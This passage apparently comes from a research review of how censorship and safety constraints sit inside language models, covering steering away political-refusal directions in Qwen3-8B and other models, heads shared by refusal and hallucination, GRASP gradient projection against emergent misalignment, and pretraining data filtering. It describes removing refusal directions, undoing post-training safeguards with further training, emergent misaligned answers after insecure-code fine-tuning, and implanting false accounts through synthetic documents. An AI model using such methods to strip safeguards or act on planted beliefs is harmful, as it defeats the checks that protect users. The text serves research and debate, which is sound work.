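| Answer | Before | After |
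|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Made up | 15.6% | 12.5% |

None of these answers confused one historical event with another. Frank concludes that in these three models the direction marks when to apply the censorship policy and does not encode the facts themselves.

The results are better evidence that the facts survived than that the models had been withholding them. Accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17. The three models had refused few political prompts before the intervention (between 2 and 5 out of 48), so there was little refusal to remove. In Phi-4-mini, a control direction for sentiment changed the refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points in one layer, more than the model's original rate of 6.3%. The evidence for a specific effect of the political direction is much stronger in Qwen3-8B, where suppressing that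 direction reduced the refusal rate from 23.6% to zero and no control direction changed the rate by more than 2.8 points.

But Qwen3-8B did not then give the facts. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao Zedong invited criticism of the party. Frank classes 72% of its 96 answers as confabulated, meaning the model made up their content: 39% were about the wrong event, 20% had the wrong date and 14% lost the subject altogether. A further 19% were incoherent, and only 1% were accurate. Frank infers that in this model the direction carries knowledge of the event as well as the signal to censor it.

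General damage to the model could also explain the answers, because they came from interventions of several strengths, some of which may have been too strong. However, suppressing the safety direction in the same model produced nearly as many incoherent answers (15%) but none about the wrong event, which makes general damage less likely.

The way Frank estimated the political direction could also explain the entanglement. The direction came from prompts on only a few political subjects, so it may partly represent the subjects themselves. When Frank estimated it from prompts on eight political subjects, suppressing it lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. The experiments therefore show that this direction mixes knowledge and constraint, but a different direction might separate them. The intervention also didn't erase any facts, since it left the weights unchanged.

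### Political and safety directions

Developers might also want to remove political censorship without weakening refusals of dangerous requests. Frank compared the directions for the two constraints to see whether they share a representation. The political and safety directions were nearly independent in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, where their cosine stayed between −0.03 and 0.07 at every depth. In Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, the cosine was 0.93 in layers 4 to 6, fell to 0.51 by the middle of the network and was slightly negative near the end.

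The early coupling in GLM-4-9B depended on the choice of prompts. When Frank estimated the political direction from a broader set of prompts, the cosine at layer 6 fell to 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.16 to 0.30. The model may process a few political subjects much as it processes harmful requests, but not politics in general.

A cosine near zero between the directions for two constraints is only weak evidence that the constraints work independently, because random directions in thousands of dimensions also have a cosine near zero. Later layers could still send both signals to the same refusal mechanism. Frank reports that suppressing the safety direction in Qwen3-8B also removed its political censorship, which would fit this. But 58% of the answers in that test were still refusals or evasions, so the effect was partial at most.

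Frank also applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, where it had no clear effect on refusals. The cosine similarity between the two models' political directions was 0.004. Frank takes this as evidence that each laboratory's models route political content in their own way. The evidence is weak, because a direction copied between unrelated networks would probably mean nothing even if both worked in the same way.

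### Components shared by refusal and hallucination

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found more direct signs that constraint and factual accuracy share components. They identified a direction that makes Llama 3 8B Instruct give more false answers, then steered the model the opposite way. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose, but it also answered a larger share of harmful requests.

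| Strength of steering | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

To find the cause, they disabled attention heads and measured how this changed the probabilities of true and false answers. They counted a head as a hallucination head if disabling it lowered the probability of the false answer more than that of the true one. They identified refusal heads in the same way, by comparing refusals with harmful answers. The two groups overlapped, and suppressing the top 20 heads in the overlap made the model answer many more harmful requests.

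Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that aggressive safety training can suppress a model's knowledge. Their experiments do not establish this, because they include no comparison with the base model. The main text also omits the size of the overlap and the effect of suppressing 20 other heads. Steering may have made the model more willing to answer any question, including those that call for a true answer. In their example of a more truthful response, the model lists crime rates for different groups, and most of the figures end in "44" and a decimal, which suggests it made them up.

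An attention head can also carry several signals at once, so refusal and knowledge may be separable even if they share a head. Other work suggests that removing refusal usually has side effects. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that removing it made models from two families more optimistic in unrelated decisions and changed how confident they said they were.

### Protecting refusal while a model learns something else

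Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features within the overlapping heads that were related to refusal but not hallucination. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about everyday knowledge while protecting those features. At each training step, the gradient, written g, gives the change to the weights that would most improve the answers. They subtracted the part of it that lay in the space spanned by the refusal features:

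protected gradient = g − (part of g along the refusal features)

Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA raised the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 67.2% to 76.4%, and protected training raised it to 75.1%. The model answered 2.9% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA and 0.6% after protected training. When 10% of the training examples contained harmful answers, those shares rose to 55.2% and 4.0%, while the two versions' average accuracy was within two points of each other. The comparison somewhat favours the protected method, which also used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary LoRA did not. Even so, it shows that a model can learn a new task without losing most of an existing constraint.

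### Removing a side effect by gradient projection

The method just described requires researchers to know in advance what they want to protect. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, which looks for an unwanted side effect of the data without labels. It relies on the task and the side effect changing the weights differently. A dataset of insecure code covers many kinds of vulnerability, so learning the task should change the weights in many directions. If every example also seems to come from a malicious author, the examples should all push the model in the same direction, towards that character.

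GRASP has three stages. Researchers first fine-tune the model normally with LoRA. For each weight matrix, they then find the strongest single component of the change, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length 1. Finally, they discard the fine-tuned weights and train again from the start, subtracting that component from the gradient at every step:

g′ = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

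Suppose u and v are both (1, 0), and the gradient is a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). Then uᵀgv is 3, and uvᵀ has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The projected gradient has rows (0, 1) and (2, 4). Training can still change the other three entries, but not the one associated with the side effect.

GRASP only stops training from building new reliance on a direction. Unlike deleting the direction from the model's activations, it leaves whatever the original model represents there available. In theory, a task spread evenly over r directions loses at most about 1/√r of its gradient, so a task spread over 100 directions would lose up to about 10%.

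Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In the first, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code. Afterwards, 59.1% of its answers to general questions counted as misaligned. With GRASP the figure was 0%, and the model still did nearly as well on the training task (92.3% compared with 93.9%). However, most of the misaligned answers were also incoherent. When incoherent answers were excluded, the misalignment rate was 4.0% without GRASP and 0% with it.

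Training on bad medical advice had a weaker effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GRASP reduced that model's misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without lowering its score on the training task. Removing the same direction from the activations while the model answered reduced misaligned answers to 0.3%, but lowered the training-task score from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. This supports the idea that blocking a new association does less damage than removing a representation.

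The political experiment bears most directly on neutrality. The researchers fine-tuned the same small model on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned right. The average probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated subjects, such as immigration and gun control, rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after normal fine-tuning. With GRASP, it rose to 0.397, less than half as much. The quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 after normal fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP, so the method prevented only about a quarter of the decline.

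None of these experiments trained a model to refuse or to stay neutral, and GRASP might not work well for that. If every training example is a refusal, their strongest shared effect is probably to make the model refuse, so GRASP could remove the constraint and leave the incidental changes. Keeping the constraint would require almost the opposite, an update limited to the direction of refusal. Rank-1 LoRA does something similar, which may be why it avoided most of the safety tax in reasoning models.

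### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering pretraining data keeps a model from learning the knowledge, so no constraint has to hide it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They tested the models with questions about less sensitive biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

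The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. These documents made up about 8% of the pretraining data. The stricter version removed all of them. The milder version also ran a trained classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage of pretraining and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

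The filtered models scored no better than chance on the restricted subject when they had to complete an answer without seeing any options. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, whereas researchers can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within several hundred steps.

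Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, scrambles a model's activations when they represent a forbidden subject. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly weakened this safeguard and partly restored the hidden knowledge, but it did not do so in the filtered models. Honesty training also recovered facts from the censored Qwen models because those models still contained them.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking mostly prevented this, although no combination of defences withstood every test. The experiments covered only one subject and fairly small models that had not been trained as assistants.

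Filtering training data seems to work less well on behaviour. Removing toxic text did not consistently make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can learn from many sources. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to keep a model from learning what happened in Tiananmen Square, but not to make it politically neutral.

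### Whether a constraint should be shallow or deep

A shallow constraint preserves a model's knowledge but can be removed. Deeper constraints are harder to remove, and also harder to correct if the developer has hidden the wrong thing. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes three depths of control. Filtering pretraining data fundamentally changes what a model knows. Post-training makes persistent changes that others can still train away. Instructions and filters added when the model is in use are superficial and leave its knowledge untouched. Journalists at the *Financial Times* saw an example of this last kind when the Chinese model Yi-large generated an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which then disappeared and was replaced by a refusal.

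Ball and Hackemann argue that all these methods can serve any purpose, so better safeguards also give censors better tools. They cite a report that China's regulator requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A technique that makes refusals of weapons questions harder to remove would also make these refusals harder to remove. In *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a statement from their university, LMU Munich, Hackemann says a refusal may mean that a developer "deliberately aligned" the model to withhold information it has.

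Ball and Hackemann do not want researchers to stop working on alignment, because unsafe models can also cause serious harm. They call instead for tests that detect suppressed information, more openness about training and a wider choice of models. They also discuss a libertarian view that goes further and regards methods for getting around safeguards as a kind of "freedom insurance", like the virtual private networks people use to avoid internet censorship. Others might think the danger is exaggerated, since governments can already ban models they dislike and some democracies have laws against manipulation. Ball and Hackemann reply that many countries have no such laws and may struggle to enforce them on foreign models.

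Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that alignment depends on context and preferences, whereas capability control should set hard limits that hold even when someone deliberately tries to get around them. By that standard, it is not enough to discourage a model from using dangerous knowledge that remains in its weights.

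The two positions conflict less when they concern different kinds of knowledge. The case for filtering is strongest for detailed knowledge of biological weapons, which few people need and which could do great harm if it spread. It is much weaker for historical events, because the main risk is that people never learn about them. But a filter works the same way whether or not its target is legitimate, so separating these cases depends on who chooses what to remove and whether outsiders can check.

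A shallow constraint also leaves knowledge accessible only to people who can remove the constraint. Researchers with a model's weights can retrain it, but someone using a censored chatbot on a phone usually cannot. Post-training is also not always shallow. A government could ask a developer to implant a false account using synthetic documents, the method Slocum and colleagues used.
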